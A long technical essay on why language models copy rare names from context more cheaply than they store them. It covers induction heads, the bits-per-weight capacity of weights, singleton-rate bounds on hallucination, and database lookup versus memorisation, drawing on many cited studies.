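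These scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, slowed the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Doing the same with an equal number of random texts had little effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files.

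The heads eventually reached similar scores whichever texts the researchers ignored or repeated. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts during training, the induction scores rose noticeably. No small set of documents seems to be essential, which fits the failed attempts to block induction heads during training. Repetition is so common in text that a model has many opportunities to learn to copy.

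*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also reports that in-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, and presents this as direct causal evidence for the general claim. But the study intervened on the data, which in turn changed the heads, so repetitive documents might separately strengthen induction heads and improve other uses of context. Its models were also much smaller than the HAPAX models. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since better copying would count as better in-context learning on any measure that includes repeated text.

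### Which claim matters for names

Several kinds of experiment give the copying claim good support. Removing token induction heads from models with about 7 to 8 billion weights stopped them copying random tokens. Removing the reward for copying during training left models with few induction heads and poor accuracy on names. The claim needs qualifying for familiar words, because concept induction heads can copy those too. Nobody seems to have published comparable ablations for the largest current models, so applying the claim to them assumes that they copy in the same way.

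The general claim that induction heads explain in-context learning has much weaker support. It holds for very small models if in-context learning means that loss falls over the length of a text. For learning a task from examples, function-vector heads appear to matter more, and models can acquire this ability without the usual phase change in training. Induction circuits may still contribute to this ability in ordinary models, but how much is unclear.

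The copying claim is enough to explain how a model repeats a rare name, whether or not the heads that complete Veldrakis also help it translate or name capitals. The HAPAX results give some indirect evidence that names need this copying route in particular. The HAPAX model's concept induction heads scored about as well as the ordinary model's, but the HAPAX model gave the right person's name only 19.9% of the time. This is consistent with concept heads being unable to supply the spelling of most names, though the model had also learned to avoid repetition, which could explain part of the failure.

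## Why are rare facts hard to store in weights?

If an article never states where Marta Veldrakis was born, the model can't copy the answer and has to recall it from its weights. For an obscure person, this can fail for three reasons. The weights may not have the capacity to store every fact. The training text may state the fact too few times for the model to learn it. Or the training text may not contain the fact at all, in which case a model that imitates the text will tend to make up a plausible birthplace. A larger model has more capacity, but that doesn't help it recall a fact that was missing from its training text.

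### How a model recalls a stored fact

*Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, traced how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could name correctly. A single token of a name seldom identifies an athlete, so the model has to respond to a combination of tokens.

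The model retrieves an athlete's sport in three steps. In the first two layers, attention heads combine the tokens of the name at the position of its last token. The next few feed-forward layers, roughly the third to the seventh, turn the combination into a vector that encodes facts about the athlete, including the sport. Much later, heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last token of the name and extract the sport. The most important one is in the seventeenth layer.

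The team tested the extraction step by replacing everything from that layer on with a fixed readout derived from that head's weights. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the text before the name and all attention from the third layer on. The remaining feed-forward layers still led to the right sport for up to 94% of athletes. The model therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, whether or not the text requires it.

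Extraction is much like copying, since a head moves information from an earlier position to the current one. The lookup uses more of the model's capacity. An induction head can apply one matching rule to every name, but the feed-forward layers need weights that connect the combination of the tokens Marta, Vel, dra and kis to Tartu. The experiment covered only three sports in one small model, though its results agree with earlier research on recall.

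### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with made-up facts, so they knew exactly how much information there was to store. They invented between 10,000 and 10 million people and randomly assigned each person a birth date, a pronoun, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 subjects and one of 263 employers. These details total 47.6 bits per person, of which the birth city accounts for $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits.

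They trained transformers with 1 million to 500 million weights on short biographies of these people, then calculated how many bits each model had stored per weight:

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of weights, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible sets of details. The model's losses on the names and the details, in nats, are $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the model always gives the right details, $p_2$ is 0 and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If it can only guess, $e^{p_2}$ equals $S_0$ and the details contribute nothing.

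When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. When it stated each fact 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per weight. At these rates Marta's birthplace would take up the equivalent of 4 to 8 weights, although a network spreads each fact over many weights that also hold other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

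That suggests weights have plenty of room for facts, though these models trained only on biographies. In another experiment, seven of every eight training tokens were junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut capacity for those facts by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per weight. When each appeared 1,000 times, the junk cut capacity by a factor of only 1.3. Since the same weights can hold far more when facts recur more often, the 20-fold loss comes from a failure to learn rather than a shortage of room. Starting every useful document with a special token reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, presumably because it helped the model distinguish useful text from junk.

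Real facts are also less random than these, and correlated facts take less space. Allen-Zhu and Li excluded the city where each person worked from their count because it followed from the employer. If Marta's name and university narrowed her birthplace to 20 equally likely cities, storing it would take 4.3 bits instead of 7.6. But some information must always be stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example that a model able to narrow an institution's founding year to a 500-year range must still store about 9 bits to specify the year.

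Estimates of capacity vary with the data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that models in the GPT family store about 3.6 bits per weight, but they measured this using random data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that this figure and Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit figure apply to particular dataset sizes. It finds that the smallest vector dimension that allows perfect memorisation grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data. That can't continue indefinitely, since a weight of fixed precision can hold only a fixed number of bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's result also held while the number of people varied a thousandfold.

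### A matrix as a store of facts

Theory helps to explain why capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with the simplest possible store, a single matrix:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Each name $x$ has a vector $e_x$, and its answer $f(x)$ has a vector $u_{f(x)}$. The matrix $W$ stores these pairs. If Marta's answer is Tartu, multiplying $W$ by the vector for Marta gives the vector for Tartu, plus interference from every other pair. If the vectors are random, $d$-dimensional and of length 1, the right answer scores about 1. With $N$ pairs, the interference adds a random amount to each answer's score, typically about $\sqrt N / d$. The number of pairs can therefore approach $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix, before wrong answers begin to outscore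 the right one.

Nichani and colleagues prove that capacity is proportional to the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors, for both this matrix and a feed-forward layer. A one-layer transformer can store its facts in either its attention matrices or its feed-forward layer. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that removing every feed-forward layer from their models did not reduce capacity when each fact appeared 1,000 times. When each fact appeared only 100 times, removing those layers cut capacity by more than a third.

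Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, give the exact limit for the best possible matrix. As $d$ grows, the largest number of pairs $p$ that it can store satisfies

$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac12$$

For $d = 1{,}000$, this gives about 46,000 pairs in a million weights, or roughly 0.7 bits per weight. The interference estimate explains this limit. With 46,000 pairs, a wrong answer's score is typically about 0.21 in size, and the highest of 46,000 such random scores is about 4.6 times that, or roughly equal to the right answer's score of 1. In the simple sum, the right answers' scores vary too, so some fall below the highest wrong score well before the number of pairs reaches this limit. The best matrix avoids this by raising every right answer's score to just above the highest wrong one. Giorlandino and colleagues derive the limit from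 a simplified problem, but they cite a separate proof for the original one. A full transformer can store more than 0.7 bits per weight, since it also learns the vectors and has nonlinear layers.

Nichani and colleagues also show which facts a full store should give up. Suppose a model has $B$ bits for facts, each fact has $M$ equally likely answers, and $p(x)$ is how often fact $x$ comes up, in order from the most to the least frequent. Then the expected loss satisfies

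$$\mathbb E[L] \;\ge\; \log M \sum_{x \,\ge\, \lceil B/\log M \rceil} p(x)$$

A model with $B$ bits of storage can hold about $B/\log M$ facts. The loss is lowest if it stores the most frequent ones, and every other fact adds the full $\log M$ to the loss each time it comes up. If frequency falls with rank $x$ as $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1, the loss can fall no faster than $B^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1.2$, halving the loss takes about 32 times as many bits. Training that minimises average loss should therefore drop Marta's birthplace long before Dante's.

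### Learning from a few documents

A model with spare capacity can still fail to learn a fact that rarely appears in its training text. Badhe and colleagues note that the expected change to the weights from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in that text. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues showed the effect in models' answers by comparing accuracy with the number of relevant training documents. According to Li's summary of a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, models recalled less popular facts unreliably, but retrieval could supply them.

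In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a transformer with eight layers and 44 million weights (not counting embeddings) learned facts from invented biographies. They tested it on sentences whose wording it hadn't seen for that person. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level achievable with these statistics and no information about individuals. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

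During the plateau, the model is forming the attention heads that connect an answer to the name. Until these heads work, an error in predicting "Tartu" hardly changes what the model does at "Veldrakis", so the fact can't accumulate there. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already finished the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

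When some people appeared in the training data more often than others, the plateau was shorter, because heads that form while the model learns about famous people also work for everyone else. But once the heads existed, the model took longest to learn about the people who appeared least often. It could use a recall circuit learned from more famous people to recall Marta's birthplace, but it would still need to see that birthplace stated repeatedly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt thresholds in learning facts from mixed data, and a power law relating the threshold frequency to model size.

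Adding rare facts after the main training is difficult too. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its accuracy on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network without attention behaved similarly, so fine-tuning seems to damage the stored facts themselves.

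### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect the error rate on such facts to the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

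Facts that appear only once in the training text, called singletons, indicate how much that text has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, the next birthday will belong to somebody outside the sample about a fifth of the time, according to an estimate Alan Turing devised. A model could remember every birthday it saw once and still get these new ones wrong, because it never saw them.

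The full theorem has several correction terms. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday) and $N$ is the number of training statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the answers it rates as likely with how often those answers occur in the data. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million statements give a minimum error rate of about 18%. With 1 million statements, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%.

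Experiments support the direction of the effect. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) varied the share of facts that appeared once in artificial training data, and models produced more false statements as that share rose. The bound doesn't cover every rare fact, though. An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. If three training documents give Marta's birthplace and the model still gets it wrong, the cause must be something else, such as capacity or exposure.

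A model can also avoid the errors by answering "I don't know", but this leaves the question of Marta's birthday unanswered and makes the model miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. Later training can teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Is the fact missing or just hard to recall?

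A wrong answer doesn't prove that the weights lack the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words. It counted a stored fact as known if the model also answered four separate questions about it correctly. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by naming a club and asking which band first played there.

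GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without any reasoning before the answer, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. With reasoning, they failed on 11% to 12%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between popular and obscure facts was mostly a difference in recall:

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
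| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The definitions explain part of the gap between storage and recall, since a fact needs only one success to count as stored but four to count as known. They can't explain why results are so much worse for obscure facts, because the same definitions apply to popular ones. With reasoning, models built for it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what is already in its weights.

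Larger models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, failures to recall stored facts made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Capacity no longer seems to be the main obstacle for facts on Wikipedia in the largest models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

Facts about a person like Marta, who may appear in only three documents, are much harder to store than facts from a little-read Wikipedia page. Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions that extended to more obscure facts. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within statistical error, although models have become much better at reasoning for their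 size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably name both the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

Li's evidence has weaknesses. It comes from a single-author company preprint, and the method discarded any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filtering builds part of the relationship with model size into the test. Still, the evidence agrees with the Gemma results that larger models store more rare facts.

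More weights therefore raise the capacity limit, and seem to let a model learn a fact from fewer statements of it. They don't by themselves make a stored fact easy to recall. They also don't change the limit on facts seen only once, because the theorem holds for any learning algorithm and any model size.

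## Why might copying be cheaper than storing rare facts?

A model can recall Marta Veldrakis's surname or birthplace only if it uses some of its capacity to store these facts and has seen enough training text about her to learn them. If the facts appear in its context, the model can instead copy them with a circuit it already uses to copy other things.

Copying rare names and facts may be cheaper than storing them, in the sense of needing fewer weights and less training text for each fact, leaving aside the memory that copying uses while the model runs. The argument assumes that texts repeat the names they mention, so there is usually something to copy, and that one circuit can copy any name. It also assumes that stored facts take up weights in proportion to their number, and that a rare fact comes up too seldom for storing it to be of much use relative to the weights it occupies.

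### Texts repeat their names

How rare a name is across a corpus has little bearing on how often it recurs in a text that has already mentioned it. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, showed this with news stories from the Associated Press. He split each story into two halves and counted how often a word from the first half appeared again in the second. In 1990 the word "hostages" appeared in the second half of 56% of the stories that had it in the first half, and in 0.7% of the other stories. Surnames and first names behaved very differently:

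| Name (1990 stories) | In the second half, all stories | In the second half, if in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.06% | 90% |
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% |
| Escobar | 0.11% | 47% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% |
| George | 2.5% | 11% |

About 0.6% of stories mentioned Noriega. If each mention were independent of the others, only about 0.004% would have mentioned him twice. In fact, about 0.45% did, which is three quarters of the stories that mentioned him at least once.

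Counts for any single rare word are too small to be reliable, so Church pooled words that appeared in the same number of stories. The chance of a first mention rose by several orders of magnitude from the rarest words to the most common, but the chance of a second mention, given a first, hardly changed. If the same is true of other kinds of text, an article that mentions Veldrakis once is about as likely to mention her again as it would be if she were famous.

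These figures come from news stories more than thirty years old, so they don't measure how much of a modern training corpus consists of repeated names. The larger figures given earlier, 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu (Godey and Artzi) and 31.7% in the Pile, a large public training corpus (Şahin and colleagues), don't measure this either, because both include common words.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) separates out the rare pairs, defined as those that occur at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens. *Just read twice* (2024) uses a name to illustrate the idea. In a story that mentions the Maison Bergey twice, the second "Bergey" counts if "Maison Bergey" was a rare pair in the training text, because the model then has to rely on the context. In stretches of 2,048 tokens, the shares are:

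| Corpus and tokenizer | Completes any repeated pair | Completes a repeated rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Llama 2 | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu, GPT-2 | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| Pile, Llama 2 | 40.8% | 3.8% |
| Pile, GPT-2 | 43.7% | 4.3% |

An earlier study, *Zoology* (2023), reported 6.4% for the Pile. The newer count left out several sources that made up about a quarter of the original corpus, which may explain part of the difference.

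Most repetition is therefore of common pairs, which a model can often predict without copying. But rare pairs have a disproportionate effect on loss because each one is hard to predict without copying. If, for example, 4% of tokens complete a repeated rare pair and copying reduces the loss on each by 8 bits, the average loss falls by 0.32 bits per token. The total loss of the ordinary 1-billion-weight model that Şahin and colleagues trained on the Pile was about 3.9 bits per token, so training would strongly favour copying if it reduced loss by that much.

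Names recur within a text more often than facts do. An article about Marta may use her surname a dozen times, but it will probably state her birthplace only once, if at all. A search system or a user therefore often has to supply the text from which the model can copy a fact.

### One circuit copies any name

The cost of an induction circuit doesn't depend on how many names it copies. In the smallest GPT-2, each of a head's four matrices connects the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to the head's own 64. That makes about 197,000 weights per head and 393,000 for a previous-token head and an induction head together. At 2 bits per weight, the same weights could store about 786,000 bits. If the last two tokens of a surname take 16 bits, that is enough for the endings of roughly 49,000 surnames. Beyond that number, copying needs fewer weights than storage, and each further name costs it nothing.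 (This is only a rough comparison, since a stored ending is available at the first mention and a copied one isn't.)

Ordinary transformers don't copy every token equally well. Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million weights on an artificial task in which each sequence repeats a single symbol, drawn at random from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary transformer was only 34% accurate. Godey and Artzi attribute the failure to the output layer. During training, the error signal has one component for every token in the vocabulary, but it must pass back through a vector of only 576 numbers. In a model trained on normal text, they found that the output layer lost more than 99% of the signal's magnitude. Their own models, which have an extra component that copies by pointing at positions in the context, solved the task at every vocabulary size.

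This objection concerns vocabulary tokens more than names. A model has a fixed number of tokens to learn, about 49,000 in Godey and Artzi's larger models, and a new surname doesn't add any. Vel, dra and kis each occur in many other words, so the model can learn to output all three even if the name Veldrakis never appears in training.

Distance is a second difficulty. Godey and Artzi gave an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights a sequence of 1,024 random tokens followed by a repeat. Its loss on the repeat was 13.8 nats per token, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability. The whole sequence was half the length of the contexts it had trained on, so the model was used to inputs that long. In shorter tests, with 64 tokens and a repeat, 13 to 15 heads in their ordinary models acted as induction heads, compared with four in the models with the extra component.

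I don't think this refutes the premise, though it does raise the price.

Copying a long run of random tokens is much harder than copying a surname in an article, where the topic and the sentence also help to identify the right passage. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which has often appeared earlier in the passage. In models with full attention, the extra component raised accuracy on this test only from 44.5% to 46.9%. Ordinary heads therefore seem to work in real text, though they copy somewhat less well than they could. Whether a model uses two heads or fifteen, it doesn't need more of them to read about more people.

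### Stored facts need weights in proportion to their number

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove two results that compare what a model needs to store facts with what it needs to look them up. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. The storage result is a lower bound on the number of weights, which follows from a counting argument.

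Suppose there are $|N|$ names, and each has a value for every attribute $a$ in a set $A$, such as a birthplace or an occupation. If attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values, one person's facts can take $\prod_a |V_a|$ different combinations. The facts about everybody can take that number raised to the power $|N|$. A model with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings. Each setting gives one fixed answer to each question, so two sets of facts that differ only in Marta's birthplace require two different settings. A model that can learn any set of facts perfectly must therefore satisfy

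$$2^{bP} \;\ge\; \Big(\prod_{a \in A} |V_a|\Big)^{|N|}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{|N|}{b} \sum_{a \in A} \log_2 |V_a|$$

Doubling the number of people doubles the minimum number of weights.

Houliston and colleagues gave each invented person a birthplace with 7 possible values, a birth date with 16,800, an address with 213 and an occupation with 100. These take 2.8, 14.0, 7.7 and 6.6 bits, or about 31.2 bits per person. If each weight had 16 usable bits, two weights per person would be enough. But the measured rate in trained models is 2 bits per weight, so each person takes 15.6 weights, or an average of 3.9 per fact.

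The measured cost was about twice that. Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 2,000 and 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest one that recalled at least 95% of the facts. Across different numbers of facts, the results roughly followed the line

$$P = 8.14 \times (\text{number of facts}) + 5171$$

A slope of 8.14 weights per fact is about 32.6 weights per person, so 31.2 bits per person works out to just under 1 bit per weight. Training length may account for part of the gap. The models trained for up to 100,000 steps of 128 samples each. If each sample contained one question, a model learning 32,000 facts would have seen each fact about 400 times. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures and 2 bits after 1,000, so a result between the two would not have been surprising. The models here were also far smaller than most of theirs.

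The bound covers only the worst case, in which the model must be able to learn every possible combination of facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* gives a version that holds on average. It uses mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the facts. A model with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each can't hold more than $bP$ bits of information about its data, however it is trained.

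Real facts are also related to each other. Houliston and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving people with the same surname the same values with some probability, and drawing the values at random otherwise. As that probability rose, smaller models could store the facts. Related facts need fewer weights each, but the total still grows in proportion to the part of the facts that the model can't infer. On their smallest datasets, the number of weights needed rose roughly with the square root of the number of facts instead of linearly, and they don't explain why.

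The number of weights needed grows in proportion to the number of facts, but the total can still fit in existing models. At 15.6 weights per person, storing the birthplaces, birthdays, addresses and jobs of eight billion people would take about 125 billion weights, less than a tenth of the size of the largest open models. Finding enough training text would be harder. If each fact needed 1,000 statements of ten tokens to reach that rate, the model would have to read 320 trillion tokens of these facts, and no such text exists for ordinary people. The lack of text may therefore limit storage more than the number of weights does.

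### Copying a name into a database query

The second result of Houliston and colleagues is an upper bound on the number of weights a model needs when it can query a database. They prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people, as long as the database holds the answers. The number of weights it needs grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, and doesn't depend on the number of names or values.

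The model has to read the question, write a query that contains the right name, and then copy the database's answer into a sentence. Suppose the question "Where was Marta Veldrakis born?" splits into eight tokens: Where, was, Marta, Vel, dra, kis, born and the question mark. The model must write "FIND birthplace FOR" and then the name.

The model first identifies which attribute the question is about. For each attribute, it stores the opening words of the matching question, such as "Where was" for birthplace. Each token that matches the opening at the right position adds 1/2 to a running total, and any other token subtracts 2. The total is exactly 1 only at "was", so at that point the model can identify the attribute and where the name begins. It then calculates the name's length. The question mark comes six positions after "was", and the ending "born?" takes up two of those positions, so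 the name has four tokens.

The model then writes "FIND birthplace FOR", which occupies positions 9 to 11. Marta is at position 3, so an attention head at FOR looks back eight positions and copies Marta. At position 12, which now holds Marta, the head again looks back eight positions and copies Vel. The next two steps copy dra and kis in the same way. After four tokens, the model stops copying and closes the query.

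Houliston and colleagues attribute this step to an induction head in their main text, but in their detailed proof the head finds each token by calculating its position rather than by matching the token before it. The difference matters most at the start of the name. FOR doesn't occur in the question, so an induction head would have nothing to match and couldn't begin with Marta. Once the query contains Marta, an ordinary induction circuit could find the earlier Marta and continue with Vel. Calculating positions also avoids mistakes when a name contains the same token twice.

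The weights in this construction store the question templates and a procedure for copying, but nothing about Marta. The bound depends on the number of attributes because the weights store information about each one. Answering a new kind of question, such as one about her employer, would need new weights, but the existing weights could answer the same questions about a new person.

The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that questions follow fixed templates, names have a maximum length, and the database always returns the right value for a well-formed query. A question about "the engineer who built the bridge at Tartu" gives the model no name to copy. If two people are called Marta Veldrakis, the model needs more than the name to tell them apart.

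### Where the facts go

Looking facts up doesn't reduce the number of bits the whole system stores, because the database still has to hold the facts. It needs at least the same 31.2 bits per person, and in practice more, because it stores them as text. A birth date written as 19/05/1998 takes ten characters, or 80 bits in the usual encoding, whereas a perfectly compact code for 16,800 possible dates would take about 14 bits.

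Copying facts from a database saves trained weights. Somebody can add a person to the database by writing one record, without hundreds of training examples, and can correct a birthplace by changing one field. The two bounds therefore differ in where the facts are kept, and the theorem doesn't count the storage the database uses. That is reasonable if the database already exists, as an encyclopedia or a company's records do, but less so if somebody has to collect the facts first. If no source describes a person, neither the database nor the weights will contain facts about them.

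The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. To test this, Houliston and colleagues trained small models to write database queries, using the same invented people. For small sets of facts, these models needed to grow with the number of facts, much as the memorising models did. Beyond about 1,000 facts, or 250 people, the required size stayed nearly constant.

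The models had changed their method at that point. With fewer than 1,000 facts, they memorised the database they were trained on, and did worse on a database of new people than a model that gives the same answer to every question. With more facts, they could write correct queries about people who had never appeared in training. So access to a database didn't lead a model to copy names if it could memorise its examples instead. The figure of 1,000 presumably depends on model size and the form of the questions, so it shouldn't be taken as a general threshold.

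### Teaching facts to a trained model

Houliston and colleagues also compared the two methods in six models that had already learned language, with 135 million to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each model to answer from memory and another to query a database, using between 500 and 50,000 of the invented facts, until both versions answered at least 95% of questions correctly.

The researchers also tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a passage, to check for other changes. The models that queried a database kept nearly all of their original accuracy, regardless of the number of facts. The models that memorised facts got worse as they learned more. The small ones lost the most accuracy, but even the larger ones declined after more than 10,000 facts. Memorising also changed the models' predictions on 100 unrelated prompts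 much more than querying a database did.

Models learned to query a database in fewer than 20 training steps once the set of facts was large enough. Memorising took longer as the number of facts grew, and 50,000 facts took thousands of steps. Querying was quick to learn partly because of what the models already knew. The Llama models, which seem to have been better prepared for using tools, learned it faster than the SmolLM models. Training on queries was slightly unstable, and stopping early helped.

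These results support the claim that adding rare facts to a finished model harms its general ability. They are weaker evidence about a model that sees the same facts during its original training. Fine-tuning only on new facts is a harsh test, because the model no longer sees the text that taught it everything else. A fairer comparison would have mixed in some of the old text, which helped a little in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. HellaSwag is also only one measure of general ability. The loss of accuracy could come from a lack of capacity, as Houliston and colleagues suggest, or from large weight changes that disturb what the model had learned. In runs on both 500 and 50,000 facts, most of the damage came early in training. If the new facts were gradually filling up the weights, one might expect the damage to build up more steadily.

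### A rare fact seldom repays its cost

Suppose a fact takes $H$ bits to store, and knowing it saves $H$ bits of loss each time the model has to predict it without help from the context. If that happens $n$ times in the training text, the saving per bit of capacity is

$$\frac{nH}{H} = n$$

The size of the fact cancels out, so a model with limited capacity should store the facts with the highest $n$, which is consistent with Nichani and colleagues' bound.

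A large model may have room for rare facts as well as common ones, as Calderon and colleagues' results for Wikipedia suggest. But a low $n$ makes a fact harder to learn whether or not the model has room for it, because $n$ is also the number of times that training pushes the weights towards the fact.

A fact can also be useful even if storing it barely lowers the average loss. Someone who asks where Marta was born needs the answer, however rare the question is. Each rare fact seldom comes up, but there are so many of them that questions about rare facts may be common overall. The premise is therefore about what training will tend to store, not which facts are worth having. If anything, the usefulness of rare facts strengthens the case for keeping them somewhere that doesn't depend on how often the training text mentions them.

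### How copying weakens the incentive to memorise

Copying lowers $n$ further, because a name that the model can copy is no longer one that it has to predict without help. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose an article mentions Veldrakis ten times. Leave aside Vel, which depends partly on whether a name comes next at all, and suppose that without copying or memorising, dra and kis cost 8 bits each. Over ten mentions, the two tokens cost

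$$10 \times 2 \times 8 = 160 \text{ bits}$$

A model that memorised the surname perfectly could save all 160. Now suppose that the model can copy, and that copying brings the cost down to half a bit per token. It can't help with the first mention, which still costs 16 bits. The other nine cost 1 bit each, so the total is

$$16 + 9 \times 1 = 25 \text{ bits}$$

Since the loss can't fall below zero, memorising the name could save at most 25 more bits, which is 84% less than it could save without copying.

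The result depends on how the mentions are distributed. If $D$ documents mention the name $m$ times each, the two tokens cost $h$ bits together without copying and $c$ bits with it, the loss left for memorising to remove is

$$D\,\big[h + (m-1)\,c\big]$$

The reward for memorising a name is therefore 25 bits when one document mentions it ten times, and 160 bits when ten documents mention it once each. In the second case, copying doesn't reduce the reward at all. For a model that copies well, the reward depends mainly on how many documents mention the name, and much less on the total number of mentions. Church's finding matters most here, because rare surnames tend to appear several times in a few documents, and copying then removes most of the reward for memorising them.

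Suppose three training documents each mention Veldrakis ten times, and 10,000 documents each mention a famous surname ten times. The two names have equally unpredictable tokens, and storing either name's ending takes 16 bits. The table shows the total saving from memorising each ending, with the saving per bit stored in brackets.

| | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Veldrakis (3 documents) | 480 bits (30) | 75 bits (4.7) |
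| Famous surname (10,000 documents) | 1,600,000 bits (100,000) | 250,000 bits (15,625) |

Copying reduces both by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which name is more worth storing. It matters more for Veldrakis because the reward for storing her name is already so small. If other uses of the same capacity saved 10 bits of loss per bit stored, her surname would be worth memorising only in a model that can't copy. The famous name would be worth memorising in either model.

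Copying weakens the training signal for memorising by less than it reduces the loss. When the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the size of the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$. At a loss of 8 bits, $p$ is 1/256 and $1-p$ is almost 1. At half a bit, $p$ is about 0.71 and $1-p$ is 0.29. Copying reduces the sum of $1-p$ over the 20 tokens from 19.9 to about 7.3, which leaves 36% of the signal but only 16% of the loss. Some of the remaining signal will also go into better copying, since that lowers the loss on the same tokens.

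The calculation applies to names and assumes that the model can already copy. If each article states a person's birthplace only once, $m$ is 1 and copying does not reduce the incentive to memorise it.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive as well. A small annotation model, trained on examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o, finds facts about named people and things in the training text, puts them in a database, and inserts a lookup call where each fact occurs. During training, the values returned from the database don't count towards the loss. The sentence about Marta's birthplace would then include a query and the answer "Tartu", but training would not reward the model for memorising the answer. *KARLA* (2026) describes the method as teaching the model to look facts up instead of memorising them.

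Lookup masking leaves the facts out of the loss but still trains the model to write the query, which requires copying the name of the person the query is about. This is close to the reverse of the HAPAX experiment, which left repeated pairs out of the loss.

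## What does copying cost when the model runs?

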